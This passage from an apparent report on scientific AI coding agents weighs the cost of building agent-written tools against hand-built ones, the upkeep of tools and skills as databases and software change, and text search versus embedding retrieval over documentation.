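Suppose, for illustration, that a run costs $3 when the agent starts from scratch and $1 when it uses a tool. The agent is wrong 10% of the time without the tool and 2% with it, and each wrong answer costs $50 to find and fix. The tool then saves $2 per run in running costs and, on average, $4 in fixing errors.

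| | Hand-built tool | Agent-written tool, checked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Upkeep for two years | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Break-even, running costs only | 9,000 runs | 1,500 runs |
| Break-even, including errors | 3,000 runs | 500 runs |

A better model would raise these numbers. If a fresh solution cost $2 and was wrong only 3% of the time, the tool would save $1.50 per run, and the agent-written version would need 2,000 runs to break even. But if a wrong answer cost $10,000, as it might when a laboratory designs a diagnostic test from incomplete data, the same tool would break even after about 30 runs. When errors are this expensive, a small difference in accuracy can matter far more than the price of running the model.

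The tools can also be quick to build. The AlphaGenome tools took three hours, and with them the median run time on new questions was 3.2 times shorter than with the repository alone. If a question took 3.2 minutes without the tools and one minute with them, the time saved would exceed the building time after about 82 questions, not counting time people spent checking the tools.

An agent without the tool can save and reuse a script that worked, as Claude did for QuEra's laser, but the formula assumes that it starts from scratch every time. The decision is therefore often how much to test the saved script.

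### When the database or program changes

Maintenance is the hardest part of the work to estimate, because it depends on changes that other people make. MHCflurry's developers adopted TensorFlow in 2017 and then struggled for years with updates that broke their code. Some of ChemCrow's tools stopped working within two years. Even a library in good condition needs constant work. NumPy, which much scientific software written in Python relies on, had 326 maintenance changes in 2025, according to the field report.

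A skill can go out of date without producing an error. In ScienceCUA, some manuals described a different software version from the one installed. An agent following outdated instructions for Celestia, a space exploration program, looked for controls in the wrong place. Without the skill, it might have looked at the screen first.

The maintainer of a database tool can catch many faults by rerunning queries with known answers every night, each limited to records released by a set date, as in VirBench. But if the Ebola query returned 264 sequences instead of 266, the database might have withdrawn two faulty records, or the tool might have started dropping good ones. An agent could identify the missing records and propose a repair, but someone who knows the data should approve it, since even the best agent on *SWE-bench Science* failed at more than half of the repairs.

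Ganji (2026) argues in *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* that simple text search over documentation is enough for coding agents at this stage. Many search systems compare embeddings, which have to be recalculated when documents change. Text search takes less upkeep because it matches the words themselves, so it can use a new manual at once. It also always returns the same passages for the same query.

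That is a sensible place to start, especially for a laboratory whose documents change every week. But Ganji's case study is about wireless standards, and the evidence from scientific software is less favourable. In ScienceCUA, retrieving passages from the manuals raised success rates by 1.5 to 4 points across four models, while the first version of the skills raised them by 6 to 7 points. ScienceCUA's retrieval system may have searched differently from Ganji's. In MatTools, documentation written by a model helped GPT-4o more than the official documentation did, so the quality of the text matters as well as the search.

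Text search can also miss synonyms. A search for "band gap" won't find the field that one materials database calls `Egap`, though a good agent would try other terms.

The owners of a database are usually best placed to maintain its interface, because they know about changes first. The Materials Project, for example, maintains its own MCP server. Communities such as scverse can maintain shared programs whose authors have moved on. Only a laboratory's members know its private conventions and can notice when they change. If a doctoral student writes the laboratory's skills, someone else needs to take them over before the student leaves.
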